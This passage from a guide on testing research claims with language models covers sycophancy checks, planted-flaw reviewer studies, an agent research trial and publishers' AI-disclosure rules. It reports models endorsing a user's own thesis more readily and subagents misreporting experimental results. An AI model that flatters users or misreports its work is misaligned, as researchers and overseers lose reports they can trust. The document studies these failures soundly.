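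Testing the model's answer is usually quicker and shows how much weight to give it. Such a test can't establish the thesis, because a model that is usually right about such claims can still be wrong about this one.

### Asking for the opposite thesis

The model's three paragraphs on why hedged answers go wrong would seem less impressive beside three equally good paragraphs on why they go right. The researcher can make the comparison fair in four steps.

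1. She opens a fresh chat with memory off and reuses her original prompt, changing only the direction of the thesis.
2. She allows the same sources, length and number of revisions. If she spent an hour improving the first argument, the second needs an hour too.
3. She gives both arguments to a colleague who doesn't know which side she is on and asks which is more convincing.
4. She lists the facts each argument depends on and looks for one that she can check.

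If the colleague can't choose, the quality of the first argument gave her no reason to prefer her thesis. If the colleague clearly prefers the first argument, that is only weak evidence for the thesis, since a model may produce better arguments for whichever side appears more often in its training text. A good opposing argument doesn't refute her thesis, because people can argue well against true claims.

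The last step is often the most useful. One argument about hedging assumes that hedges come from competing answers, while the other assumes that many come from trained caution about medicine and law. A researcher can therefore count how many of the model's hedges fall on medical and legal questions, a check she might never have thought of with only one argument.

### Changing the author

She can also submit the same abstract in separate chats as her own work, as a stranger's, and as the work of a rival she thinks is mistaken. Each time she asks how likely the main result is to replicate. Suppose the answers, averaged over several runs, are 85%, 70% and 45%. The evidence in the abstract was the same each time, so the 40-point spread comes from how she introduced it.

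As in Sharma and colleagues' tests, the 45% may reflect her stated doubts just as the high number reflects her hopes, so it would be a mistake to treat it as the unbiased figure. The stranger's version is the closest to a blind question, but she still needs to know how accurate the model's answers to such questions are.

Three equal answers would not show that the model can judge research. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, had two open models review 165 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. He removed the authors' names or gave them either prestigious affiliations or invented minor ones, and this made no difference to the scores. But the quality of the paper made hardly any difference either. When the models saw only the text, without names, their average scores stayed between 7.0 and 7.2 out of 10 for every group of papers, while human reviewers' averages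 ran from 3.4 for clear rejections to 6.8 for clear acceptances. (He varied who had written the paper, not whether the user had, so the models might still have favoured a user's own work.)

### Submitting control claims

A more informative test uses 20 claims she knows to be true and 20 she knows to be false, all close to her subject and about as hard to judge as her thesis. She writes them in the same style, with the same amount of supporting argument. Before submitting them, she decides what counts as an endorsement, such as a probability above 50%. She then submits each claim twice, in separate fresh chats, once as her own thesis and once as a blind question.

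Here are some invented results.

| How she asks | True claims endorsed | False claims endorsed | Likelihood ratio | 95% interval | 50% becomes, if the model endorses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As her own thesis | 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.5 | 53% |
| As a blind question | 15 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 2.5 | 1.2 to 5.1 | 71% |

The model endorsed fewer true claims when she asked blind, yet its endorsement was worth more, because it endorsed far fewer false ones.

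The intervals show how little 40 claims can settle. If a model endorses a of m true claims and b of n false ones, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is approximately

√(1/a − 1/m + 1/b − 1/n)

For the blind questions, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is √(1/15 − 1/20 + 1/6 − 1/20), or 0.365. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 2.5 / e^(1.96 × 0.365) to 2.5 × e^(1.96 × 0.365), or from 1.2 to 5.1. So a blind endorsement could raise a 50% probability to anywhere between 55% and 84%. With 200 claims of each kind and the same rates, the interval for the ratio would narrow to between 2.0 and 3.1.

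She can be more confident that asking blind made a difference. The model endorsed 16 of the 20 false claims when she presented them as her own, but only 6 of them when she asked blind. If asking blind made no difference, a drop that large would occur no more than about 3% of the time, whichever claims changed.

The bigger danger is that the controls were in the model's training data. Suppose 8 of the 20 true claims came from published papers in that data and the model endorses them all, while 8 of the 20 false claims appeared there as known errors and it rejects them all. Of the remaining claims, it endorsed 7 of 12 true ones and 6 of 12 false ones, a ratio of only 1.2. Most of the overall ratio of 2.5 came from memorised answers, which can't help with a thesis that nobody has tested.

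Unpublished results make better controls. The researcher's 400 marked answers contain many small facts that only she knows, such as whether the model got more dates wrong than place names. If she has never put the results into a chat, she can state half of these facts correctly and reverse the others. She should include some surprising truths, because a model could use common sense to judge unsurprising ones correctly and still fail on a surprising thesis.

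A whole project can also serve as a control. In Anthropic's *vibe physics*, a physicist describes supervising a model. He chose a problem whose answer he knew so that he could check every step.

### Removing or reversing the key result

A model's verdict that a paper supports its conclusion should change when the support disappears. To test this, the researcher makes three altered copies of her paper. In the first, she deletes the error rates. In the second, she swaps them, so that "sure" answers are wrong 40% of the time and "unsure" ones 15%, but leaves the discussion unchanged. In the third, she makes only harmless changes, such as switching to British spelling. She then asks for several reviews of the original and of each copy, each in a fresh chat.

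In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) ran a test like this on 133 accepted papers about AI and language processing. They had a model map how each paper's results supported its conclusions and its main finding, then break one of those links at a time. In one paper, the model added a 7% improvement that no experiment had produced. In another, it changed a score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807, so that the result no longer supported the conclusion drawn from it. Human checkers reviewed a sample of these edits and judged that about 90% damaged the paper's soundness.

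Dycke and Gurevych edited research papers to make 391 versions with broken reasoning and 540 with harmless changes, then compared the reviews that 12 automatic set-ups wrote of them. Broken reasoning should lead to more comments about soundness, fewer positive remarks and lower scores than harmless changes do. None of the set-ups showed a statistically significant difference on any of these three measures.

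This could have meant that the measures were too crude to detect a real response, so the team tested them with an artificial reviewer. It reused a review of the original paper, added a comment on the planted flaw and lowered the score. It differed significantly on all three measures. On a combined scale, its response to broken reasoning was more than 13 times as large as that of the best real system.

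Reviews also differed after harmless edits. Depending on the system, the points raised about the original and about a harmlessly edited copy overlapped by only 27–57%. So if the researcher swaps her error rates, asks once and gets a more critical review, the swap may not be the cause. She needs the harmless copy and the repeated runs to tell whether it is.

The study used older models, including GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1, and measured average changes in reviews rather than whether a review named the planted flaw. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) checked whether reviews named the flaw in 115 of the altered papers. Three existing methods running on a large open model, Qwen3.5-397B, did so in 15–21% of cases. The team's own system did so in 27%, using a model about one-fiftieth the size. They had trained this model to keep a log of the paper's claims and to update whether each was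 supported as it read. Some errors appeared in the log but not in the final review, so it may help to ask a model for its notes as well as its final review.

Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 papers, and his two models found 12.1% of them. A prompt that told them to check numbers against the results and claims against the figures raised this to 22.2%. Under the ordinary prompt, they never caught a reversed trend, such as a sentence saying that accuracy fell with depth when the tables showed it rising. The researcher makes a very similar change when she swaps her error rates. The leading models of late 2025 did better on *FLAWS* (2025), a test with 713 planted errors, but the best of them identified only 39.1%, even with ten guesses per paper.

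People miss planted errors too. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. A clean review is therefore weak evidence that a paper is sound, though these figures don't show that models are worse reviewers than people. If a model finds 22% of errors and never raises a false alarm, a review that finds nothing has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.78, or about 1.3. It would raise a 50% chance that the paper is free of such an error to 56%. When a review points to a specific error, the researcher can usually check it in a few minutes.

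Models can do much better, as they did with Furtmann and Gerard's flawed clinical excerpts. Those excerpts were short and each had one major flaw, whereas an inconsistency between a table and a sentence ten pages later is easier to overlook. The models also differed. A researcher can't tell from either result how her own model will handle her own paper, so she has reason to run the test herself.

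Even a model that notices every conclusion the results don't support is checking only whether the paper is consistent. If the researcher swapped the error rates and rewrote the discussion to match, each conclusion would still follow from its table. The model should then accept the new version as readily as the old one, so the test can't show which table is true.

### Testing the thesis itself

To test whether hedged answers are wrong more often, the researcher can write down a prediction before she collects more data, for example that over 400 new questions, the error rate will be at least 10 percentage points higher for "unsure" answers than for "sure" ones. Suppose this has an 80% chance of happening if her thesis is true and a 5% chance if it is false. Success would then have a likelihood ratio of 16, compared with 2.5 for the model's blind endorsement, and would raise the probability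 of her thesis from 50% to 94%. Failure would lower it from 50% to 17%. The prediction is useful because it would probably fail if she were wrong, whereas a prediction that the model will hedge on some questions would come true either way.

She should also record how she will analyse the data, because a model makes it easy to try many analyses and keep the best. At the usual 5% threshold, 20 independent analyses have a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" result even if there is nothing to find. Statisticians call these choices of analysis forking paths. In *Forking paths in LLMs for data analysis*, Jessica suggests that models would be better used to help analysts keep track of their assumptions and to interrupt them at the right moment.

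Rerunning the code from the raw data on a clean machine catches numbers that no program produced and steps missing from the methods section. It won't catch wrongly marked answers, because the same mistakes go in each time. To catch those, she needs a replication with new questions and ideally a different person marking them. A replication can also show whether the first result was luck, but it will repeat any faults in the design it copies. For example, if she never included the predictor that sees only the questions, repeating her count a hundred times wouldn't make up for it.

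A theorem needs a proof that an expert has followed or that software has checked. OpenAI had such a proof for only some of its 722 manuscripts. To check a claim about what a study found, someone has to read the study, though this doesn't show whether the study was right.

### Agents with working code and rejected papers

Research can pass several of these checks and still fail to answer its question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two NeurIPS conference submissions that were not yet public. One question concerned the personas that language models take on. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given unexpected kinds of data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate computing budget. The researchers who wrote the two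 papers then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

The agents handled nearly all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken machines, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce their results. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught every case.

The original authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. In the second project, the agent tried several signals that might reveal unfamiliar data, found that they didn't work and argued that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this "a huge leap". Rerunning the code would have confirmed that the signals failed, but it wouldn't have exposed the leap from those failures to the claim that no signal could work. Both graders also found the writing hard to follow, so a reader could more easily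 have been misled by the amount of work than by polished prose.

The agents received plenty of criticism from models but used it poorly. Their own review tool never recommended acceptance, and its final reviews identified many of the faults that the experts raised, including the leap. But the reviews listed these faults among many minor complaints, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to an outside review tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

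Kirgis and colleagues point out that they can't tell whether model reviewers can recognise bad research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. They had no good paper to serve as a control.

The study has other limits. It covered only two questions, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which the team discloses in the paper. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar failings, but the team still plans to test newer models.

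A single expert's verdict is also unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The researcher should therefore care more about an expert's reasons than about the verdict. She could send her claim, her table and the strongest objection she knows of to someone who favours a rival explanation, and ask what would have to be wrong for the result to mislead her. If the expert finds a serious fault, the paper doesn't establish its thesis, though the thesis may still be true.

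### Advice for people who think they have made a breakthrough

Some people need these tests urgently because a model has convinced them that they have made a major discovery. In September 2025 a writer called eggsyntax posted a guide for them on LessWrong, a discussion site, under the title *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*. It has three steps:

1. Give the project to a leading model that hasn't seen it, with memory off and a prompt that doesn't say who wrote it. Decide beforehand how much weight to put on the answer.
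2. State a specific hypothesis, register what it predicts, and run an experiment that could show it to be false.
3. Write the shortest clear version, link to the tests and politely ask people for feedback.

Deciding beforehand how much weight to give an answer makes it harder to dismiss an unwelcome one. eggsyntax also warns readers not to take that answer back to the model that encouraged them, because the model will probably persuade them that the criticism is wrong.

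The first step is to ask a blind question, although there is no record of how accurate the answers are. One commenter tried this on a draft essay arguing that aging protects the body against cancer. Gemini 2.5 Pro called it "a masterful piece of writing". Claude Opus 4.1 gave it 2 out of 10 for novelty and objected that naked mole rats resist cancer and also live exceptionally long. Both models are now old, but the example shows what to look for in a reply. The objection about mole rats is more useful to the essay's author than either model's overall opinion, because anyone can look up the facts.

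Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, objected to the guide's account of what counts as science. Steiner argued that people can do science without an experiment, by explaining existing results or finding a simpler theory that makes the same predictions. Steiner added that readers might feel the guide had set unrealistic standards to exclude them. eggsyntax agreed with most of this but feared that people fooled by a model would assume any exception applied to them.

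Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Suppose 1,000 people try the first step and 10 of them have made a real breakthrough. If the fresh model rejects 90% of the false breakthroughs and 20% of the real ones, the results are:

| | Real | False |
|---|---|---|
| Model approves | 8 | 99 |
| Model rejects | 2 | 891 |

Even among the people whose ideas the model approves, only about 7% are right. The 891 people whose false ideas it rejects may save months of work and some embarrassment. The two people whose correct ideas it rejects lose a great deal if they give up, but very little if they run a cheap experiment that shows they were right.

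So the objection is a good reason not to let a model's rejection end a project, but a much weaker reason to skip the experiment, which eggsyntax considers the more important step. For ideas that are hard to test by experiment, Steiner suggests comparing their predictions with existing data and with the predictions of the best current theory. Eggsyntax says in an addendum that a model's involvement is not in itself a reason to dismiss an idea.

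### Which test suits which claim

| Kind of claim | Example | Tests that can support it | What they may leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | This model's "unsure" answers are wrong more often. | A prediction recorded before the data, rerun code, replication | The cause, and whether other models are the same |
| Mathematical | A theorem | A proof that an expert or software has checked, and a failed search for counterexamples | Whether the formal statement matches the prose |
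| Historical | A company withdrew a product because of one complaint. | Original documents, their dates, and witnesses who didn't copy each other | What the surviving records omit |
| Philosophical | A model that outputs "I'm unsure" asserts nothing. | A check that the argument is valid, counterexamples, parallel cases, an expert who disagrees | Whether to accept the premises |

Historical claims can involve predictions too. If the complaint caused the withdrawal, people at the company should have discussed the complaint in internal messages before the decision, and a historian can write down that prediction before opening the file.

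A philosophical thesis may have no experiment at all, but the researcher can still do more than ask whether her argument sounds convincing. She should start by writing it as premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone asserts something only if they take responsibility for its being true.
2. A language model can't take responsibility for anything.
3. So a model that outputs "I'm unsure" asserts nothing.

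She can confirm for herself that the conclusion follows from the premises. If she wants a model to check longer arguments, she can adapt the control test to measure how well the model separates valid arguments from invalid ones written in the same style. That won't show whether the model can identify true premises, and she would have few agreed answers to use as controls in testing that.

She can then look for counterexamples. Someone who writes an anonymous letter accusing the mayor of taking bribes seems to be making an assertion, while ensuring that nobody can hold them responsible for it. If so, the first premise is false as it stands. A model is useful here because a counterexample's validity doesn't depend on who thought of it. She can ask for ten possible counterexamples to a premise, without saying whether she accepts it, and judge each one herself. Because a vivid description could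 sway her judgement, she should reduce each case to a sentence or two and ask people who don't know her thesis to judge it too.

Parallel cases can show that an argument proves too much. Suppose a researcher argues that a language model's output asserts nothing because the model can't take responsibility for it. A station display can't take responsibility either, yet passengers have good reason to complain if it shows the 9.15 as cancelled and the train then leaves without them. The researcher might answer that the railway company makes the assertion through the display. But then she has to explain why a developer doesn't make assertions through its model, and her thesis becomes a claim about who is asserting something rather than whether anyone is.

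She can also ask the model for the best argument for the opposite thesis and find the premise on which the two arguments disagree. Here that is probably her first premise, so she should read the philosophers who reject it and ask one of them to comment. If she can't find a version of the premise that survives their objections, she can still defend the conditional claim that if assertion requires taking responsibility, and models can't take it, then a model's "I'm unsure" is not an assertion.

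## Disclosing what the model did

Once the researcher has tested her thesis and corrected her draft, she still has to tell readers what the model did, because they can't work it out from the paper. A paragraph she wrote looks much like one a model wrote and she approved. In a disclosure statement, she should identify where the model could have affected the evidence or her judgement, so that readers know what to check.

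If the model only corrected a researcher's commas, readers need to know very little, because her evidence hasn't changed. If it marked the 400 answers in her study as right or wrong, readers need to know that, because any mistakes it made are in her results. And if her paper mentions that a model found the thesis convincing, readers need to know whether the prompt contained the thesis. Otherwise they may mistake a repetition of her own view for an independent opinion.

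### What journals and conferences require

Under most rules, a model can't be an author, and the human authors are responsible for everything in the paper. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) gives the reason in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, warning that "authoritative-sounding output" can be wrong. The rules differ on which uses authors must disclose and in how much detail.

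The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* (JCI) and its sister journal *JCI Insight* now require every paper to include a statement naming the AI tools used and the tasks they were used for. Their editors, Jackson and colleagues, write that there should be no "penalty" for using AI. They set a low threshold for disclosure in their own editorial, reporting that one of them used Google searches, which provide AI overviews.

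The non-profit publisher PLOS clarified its requirements in 2026, according to its *Research integrity and publication ethics*. *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence* (Routledge, 2026) presented the changes to the medical journal's authors in December. Enago's *PLOS AI Guidelines* quotes the policy as asking authors to name their tools, describe how they used them and explain how they evaluated the output. Manusights, a company that advises authors, adds that they should identify which parts of the work were affected. The account of how the output was checked is probably the most useful of these details to a reader.

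Other publishers leave more for the author to decide. In September 2026, Oxford University Press announced book and journal rules that cover "any significant use" of AI tools (*Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence*, 2026). Stanford Law Review's *AI Policy* (2026) defines significant use by its effect on a submission's substance, originality or reliability, and exempts minor copy editing.

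The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* (BJPS) is much stricter. BJPS's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) by Contributors, Referees, and Editors* (2026) requires authors to declare any use of AI in conceiving, researching or writing a paper, and to list the tool, the dates and the exact prompts. The more a model contributed to the arguments or the prose, the more likely the editors are to reject the paper without review. The editors accept that using AI may be reasonable when AI is the subject of the research. That exception would cover the researcher's 400 questions, but it is less clear whether it would cover using a model to draft her discussion section.

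*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found AI policies at 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences, 29 of them based closely on a professional society's policy. The Association for Computing Machinery requires authors to disclose fully any use of AI to create content. It suggests a sentence stating that ChatGPT generated "sections of this Work, including text, tables, graphs, code, data, citations, etc.", which could describe almost any paper. The Association for Computational Linguistics bases its rule on whether the model produced new text or ideas. For its 2026 conference, ICLR encouraged authors to disclose AI use in a separate section, while EMNLP, a language-processing conference, accepted a statement in the paper or in a submission checklist. None of the four society policies that Mohapatra and Pruthi examined specifies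 which details authors should give.

Journals differ even on where the disclosure should go. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* covers 32 orthopaedic and general medical journals, 28 of which require disclosure. Eleven ask for it in the methods section, four in a separate section, and some in the cover letter, which readers don't see.

### Why disclosure rates differ so much

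*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) found that about 70% of 5,114 leading journals had an AI policy in January 2025, and nearly all of those policies required disclosure. But its full-text search of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 found only 76 that disclosed AI help with writing. Other counts are far higher, including one of medical submissions in *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026).

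| Papers | Share with a disclosure | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| 75,172 journal papers published since 2023 | 0.1% | Help with writing, usually in the methods or acknowledgements |
| Submissions to JAMA Network and BMJ journals | 3.3% to 5.7% | Use in preparing the manuscript |
| 3,216 papers accepted by EMNLP 2025 | 40% | A statement in the paper or the checklist |
| 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 | 64% | A statement in the paper |

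Timing explains part of the gap. He and Bu's figure includes papers from early 2023, when only 0.01% had a disclosure. The share had risen to 0.43% by the first quarter of 2025, but the share at EMNLP later that year was still about 90 times higher.

The counting method matters too. He and Bu searched for keywords, then had a model discard passages about using AI in the research itself, because they were studying only its use in writing. A paper that disclosed only AI-written code would not have counted. Mohapatra and Pruthi counted both kinds of use. The researchers whose papers they examined also work in a field that builds these tools and is relatively open about using them.

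How a venue asks about model use probably makes the largest difference, although neither study tested this. Every author sees the question on a checklist, whereas a journal's policy may be on a web page that few authors read. Two-thirds of the 76 disclosures that He and Bu found were in journals with policies, about what one would expect if the policies had no effect and journals with and without them published similar numbers of papers on average. However, some policies may have been too recent to affect papers already on their way to publication.

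None of these percentages is the share of model users who disclose. If 80% of ICLR's authors had used a model, a 64% disclosure rate would mean that four in five users had disclosed it. He and Bu estimated that in early 2025 about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI writing for each paper with a disclosure, but their method can't distinguish a light edit, which many rules exempt, from an entire generated section.

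In Oxford University Press's survey of more than 2,600 researchers, 74% were unclear about what to report about their AI use, 44% worried that disclosure would harm how others saw their work, and only 36% recorded their use as they worked. One respondent admitted trying to "make sure my AI use is undetectable" because there were no clear rules. Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026) adds that nearly half of journal authors don't acknowledge the extent of their use.

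### What readers want to know and what authors report

Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary it was to disclose AI help with each of 21 tasks, from 1 (not necessary) to 5 (always necessary). They then used a model to classify 13,867 disclosure statements from the two conferences.

| Task | Need to disclose | Share of ICLR statements | Share of EMNLP statements |
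|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | 4.02 | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Translating a paper | 3.31 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Writing or editing code | 2.96 | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| Editing for readability | Below 2.5 | 96.5% | 81.4% |

Authors mostly disclosed the uses that readers cared about least. This doesn't show that they hid the others, because far more people use a model to polish prose than to generate data, and the survey asked whether someone who had used AI for a task should disclose it. Measuring concealment would require knowing how many papers contained undisclosed synthetic data, which can't be learned from these statements. The survey respondents had also volunteered, so they may have cared more about disclosure than most of their colleagues.

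The missing details are harder to excuse. Of the respondents, 71% expected authors to accept responsibility for the work, but only 23% of ICLR statements and 2% of EMNLP statements did so. Respondents also wanted to know how people had overseen the model (62%). They rated the need to disclose 0.44 points lower when the task was described as closely supervised, and 0.49 points higher when the author was described as barely involved. So a reader who learns only that a model "assisted with analysis" doesn't know how closely it was supervised, which would affect how worried she should be.

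Mohapatra and Pruthi also found an identical three-paragraph statement in 95 ICLR submissions. It included all the details that most survey respondents expected, such as an acceptance of responsibility. An AI-text detector classified the statement as AI-generated. It may have been accurate for some of the papers, but readers could not tell which ones.

### Choosing what to report

A rule that requires authors to disclose every use will produce long statements that nobody reads, so several researchers have tried to set a threshold. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) summarises three categories proposed by David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini. Disclosure is mandatory when the use is intentional and substantial, meaning that the model produced evidence, analysis or content that affects the conclusions, or directly shaped the text. It is optional for editing, finding references,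 brainstorming and feedback on existing ideas. It is unnecessary for incidental uses, such as accepting a suggested phrase. Mohapatra and Pruthi instead use each task's survey score, making disclosure mandatory at 3.5 and above, recommended from 2.5 to 3.5 and optional below that.

| Use | Resnik and Hosseini | Mohapatra and Pruthi | BJPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting grammar | Optional | Optional | Required, and discouraged |
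| Finding papers | Optional | Optional | Required |
| Proposing a hypothesis | Optional if it is only brainstorming | Mandatory | Required, with a risk of rejection |
| Drafting a discussion section | Mandatory | Recommended | Required, with a risk of rejection |

The third row is awkward for the researcher. She asked a model for its opinion of her thesis, and Resnik and Hosseini would let her leave feedback on an existing idea undisclosed. But the reply included an explanation about competing answers. If that explanation ends up in the paper, the model has contributed content that affects the conclusions, and she must disclose it. She can't know in May which category the conversation will belong to in July, so she should keep a record of it.

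Authors can also use an existing format to organise what they report. Kari Weaver's AID framework provides standard categories of use to replace a bare "we used ChatGPT". GAIDeT divides research into broad tasks and smaller ones, and indicates the human oversight each requires. DAISY is a form that authors fill in one category at a time. Such a form should help them remember uses they would otherwise leave out, but they can't use it to determine whether a particular idea came from the model.

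Authors may not be able to reconstruct afterwards what the model did. *Generative AI in Publishing* (Yan, Glickman and colleagues, 2026) reports a discussion among statistics and medical editors. An audience member described using many language models, over about 100 interactions, to help formulate the statistical models in a paper, and could no longer say which had suggested what. One editor, Paul Albert, advised reporting this pattern of use openly. Another, Yulin Hswen, whose journal, *JAMA*, asks for the tool, version, date, purpose and affected content, considered detailed records essential. Mark Glickman pointed out that the number of attempts matters too, because choosing the best of many outputs can bias the statistical results.

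Both approaches can be right for different parts of a paper. A reader needs the exact prompt if a model's output is data, since a small change in wording could change the result. But if a researcher spent a month discussing with the model how to phrase an argument, the reader would probably learn more from an honest summary than from 100 transcripts.

### The case for detailed disclosure in mathematics

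Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, argues that journals and conferences should require detailed statements about AI use, even though mathematics seldom involves data that a model could contaminate and a valid proof is valid whoever wrote it. He bases much of his case on reviewing for SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference that received about 50% more submissions than it expected.

Kretschmer judged at least 12 of his 42 papers to be low-quality work that relied heavily on AI. Half were easy to spot, but one of the others received good scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages and not noticed that the later proofs had no substance. The people who submitted another paper admitted that they had never read it and were testing whether a generated paper could get past human referees.

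SODA already required disclosure, but Kretschmer calls its rule "effectively useless". The rule was vague, authors who broke it rarely faced discipline, and few honest authors gave enough detail to help. People who submit papers they haven't read are unlikely to be careful or honest on the more detailed form he proposes, but it would require them to make claims that a committee could show to be false. They can truthfully write "We used AI tools" about a paper none of them has read, but they would be lying if they wrote "the second author checked the proof of Lemma 4".

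Detailed disclosure also helps referees review honest papers. A referee with two days for forty pages could start with the proofs that a model wrote and that the authors found hardest to check.

The *Leiden Declaration*, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, asks individual mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, according to The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*.

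### Does disclosure lower trust?

Some evidence supports the 44% of researchers who fear that disclosure will harm them. In a 2023 experiment that Mirończuk describes, Niszczota and Conway told 402 Americans about a researcher who had delegated part of a project either to a language model or to a PhD student. Those who read about the model considered the delegation less morally acceptable, trusted the researcher less and expected less accurate work. The participants were laypeople, and they weren't told whether the researcher had checked the output.

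A more recent study by Akpinar and colleagues, summarised by Mohapatra and Pruthi, found that disclosure can raise trust. Readers speculated about who or what had written a research abstract when it had no disclosure statement. Including one ended the speculation and made them trust the abstract more. Readers rated abstracts written by a person and edited by a model highest for clarity, and abstracts written wholly by a model lowest for quality and trust.

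These results are compatible because the two studies compared disclosure with different things. The alternative was a human assistant in the first study and silence in the second. Readers' trust in a paper without a statement depends on how likely they think it is that a model wrote it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they give 8 out of 10 for trust to a paper that a person wrote, 3 to one that a model wrote, and 7.5 to one that admits to light editing by a model. If they suspect that a model wrote 2% of the papers without a statement, they give those papers 7.9 on average, so disclosing the editing lowers an author's score by 0.4 points. If they suspect 30%, the average is only 6.5, and disclosure raises her score by a point. As suspicion grows, honest disclosure of modest use should become more attractive, though it won't help an author whose model wrote everything.

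Editors also influence whether authors disclose. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, notes that few journals explain how they evaluate a disclosure, so an author may fear being marked down for a polished paper with a statement or a clumsy one without. JCI addresses that fear by promising not to penalize disclosure. BJPS restricts model use on principle, because it regards philosophy as something persons do for other persons in order to understand. But it requires full declaration and is more likely to reject a paper the more its author declares. This gives a dishonest author a reason to stay silent, and the threat of retraction works only if someone discovers the undeclared use.

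Disclosure may be riskier for some authors than for others. Reviewers who read that a model translated a paper can infer that its author is probably not a native speaker of English, and some may mark the work down. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest hiding statements about language help until the review is over.

### Why text detectors can't do the job

When authors don't disclose that they used a model, editors may turn to detectors, which estimate from the wording how likely it is that a model wrote a text. *Disclosure is not documentation* cautions that detectors have limited accuracy and may be biased, so they are unsuitable as the sole basis for a decision about misconduct. Mirończuk cites a concern that detectors wrongly flag people writing in a second language, and another that honest authors will flatten their prose to avoid suspicion.

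Even a fairly accurate detector would lead to many false accusations. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers, of which a model wrote 50 almost entirely. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 4% of the rest will flag 45 papers correctly and 38 wrongly. If the editors rejected all 83, nearly half of the rejections would be mistakes.

Most readers need to know where a claim came from and what supports it, and even a perfect detector of machine-written text couldn't show them, because neither leaves a reliable trace in the wording. The text would be human-written if the researcher took the explanation about competing answers from a model and rewrote it in her own words, but machine-written if she had a model translate an argument that was entirely hers. Estimates of model-assisted writing across thousands of papers, such as those in biomedicine, avoid false accusations because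 they don't judge individuals.

A dated record of the work, including what the model did, protects an author better than a detector score does. If a detector wrongly flags her, the record can help because she made it before anyone accused her.

### Whether the author can defend the claim

Mirończuk argues that even a complete and honest disclosure of what the model did doesn't show that the author understands the result. He calls what is missing authorial warrant, an author's capacity to understand, justify and defend a particular claim in her part of the paper. The practical test is whether she can reconstruct the reasoning without treating the model's output as sufficient justification. She needn't have been able to produce the result alone, or be able to defend her co-authors' sections.

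Mirończuk distinguishes two ways a researcher can delegate work to a model. In routine delegation, such as formatting, the output doesn't affect the substance of her judgement. In cognitive delegation, she relies on the model to decide what counts as a good source, method or interpretation. The same task can be either kind. If a model finds 20 papers and she reads and assesses each one, the delegation is routine, but it becomes cognitive if she assumes those 20 are the whole literature because the model listed no others. Mirończuk allows cognitive delegation too, provided that she checks the result in a way that suits the task.

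An author needs both disclosure and warrant, because a paper can have one without the other. The SODA authors who never read their paper could have published every prompt and still been unable to defend a single lemma. Conversely, suppose the researcher had a model mark her 400 answers, rechecked every mark herself and never mentioned the model. She could defend every line of her table, but readers wouldn't know that seeing the model's marks first might have swayed her judgement towards them.

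It is less clear how to test for warrant. Mirończuk suggests live questioning without a model, as in a thesis defence, but acknowledges that nobody has validated the method for this purpose. A person can also be fluent without being right. After 50 rounds with a model that agrees with her, an author may have a smooth reply to every objection and still have measured nothing. An examiner should ask her for the count, the source or the step that supports the claim, and then look at it.

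Some evidence suggests that authors can unintentionally lose the ability to justify what they write. In a small preprint study of essay writing that Mirończuk cites, people who had used a language model were less able to quote from their own essays straight afterwards than people who hadn't. The essays weren't research, and someone may be able to defend a sentence they can't quote. Still, an author who can't recall a claim will probably find it hard to justify.

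A machine-checked proof is a harder case for Mirończuk's definition. Suppose a model writes a proof, Lean accepts it, and a mathematician confirms that the formal statement matches the theorem but can't follow the argument. She can point to the check to justify her belief that the theorem is true and defend it against doubters, but she doesn't understand why it is true. Whether she has warrant depends on whether "understand" applies to the theorem or to its proof. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) describes the older norm, under which authors understand the argument, verify it themselves and take responsibility for it. She doesn't meet that standard, even though her theorem is better supported than most. It seems best to treat checking and understanding as separate demands, since readers need the check to use the theorem but also need an author who can explain it if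 they want to learn from the paper.

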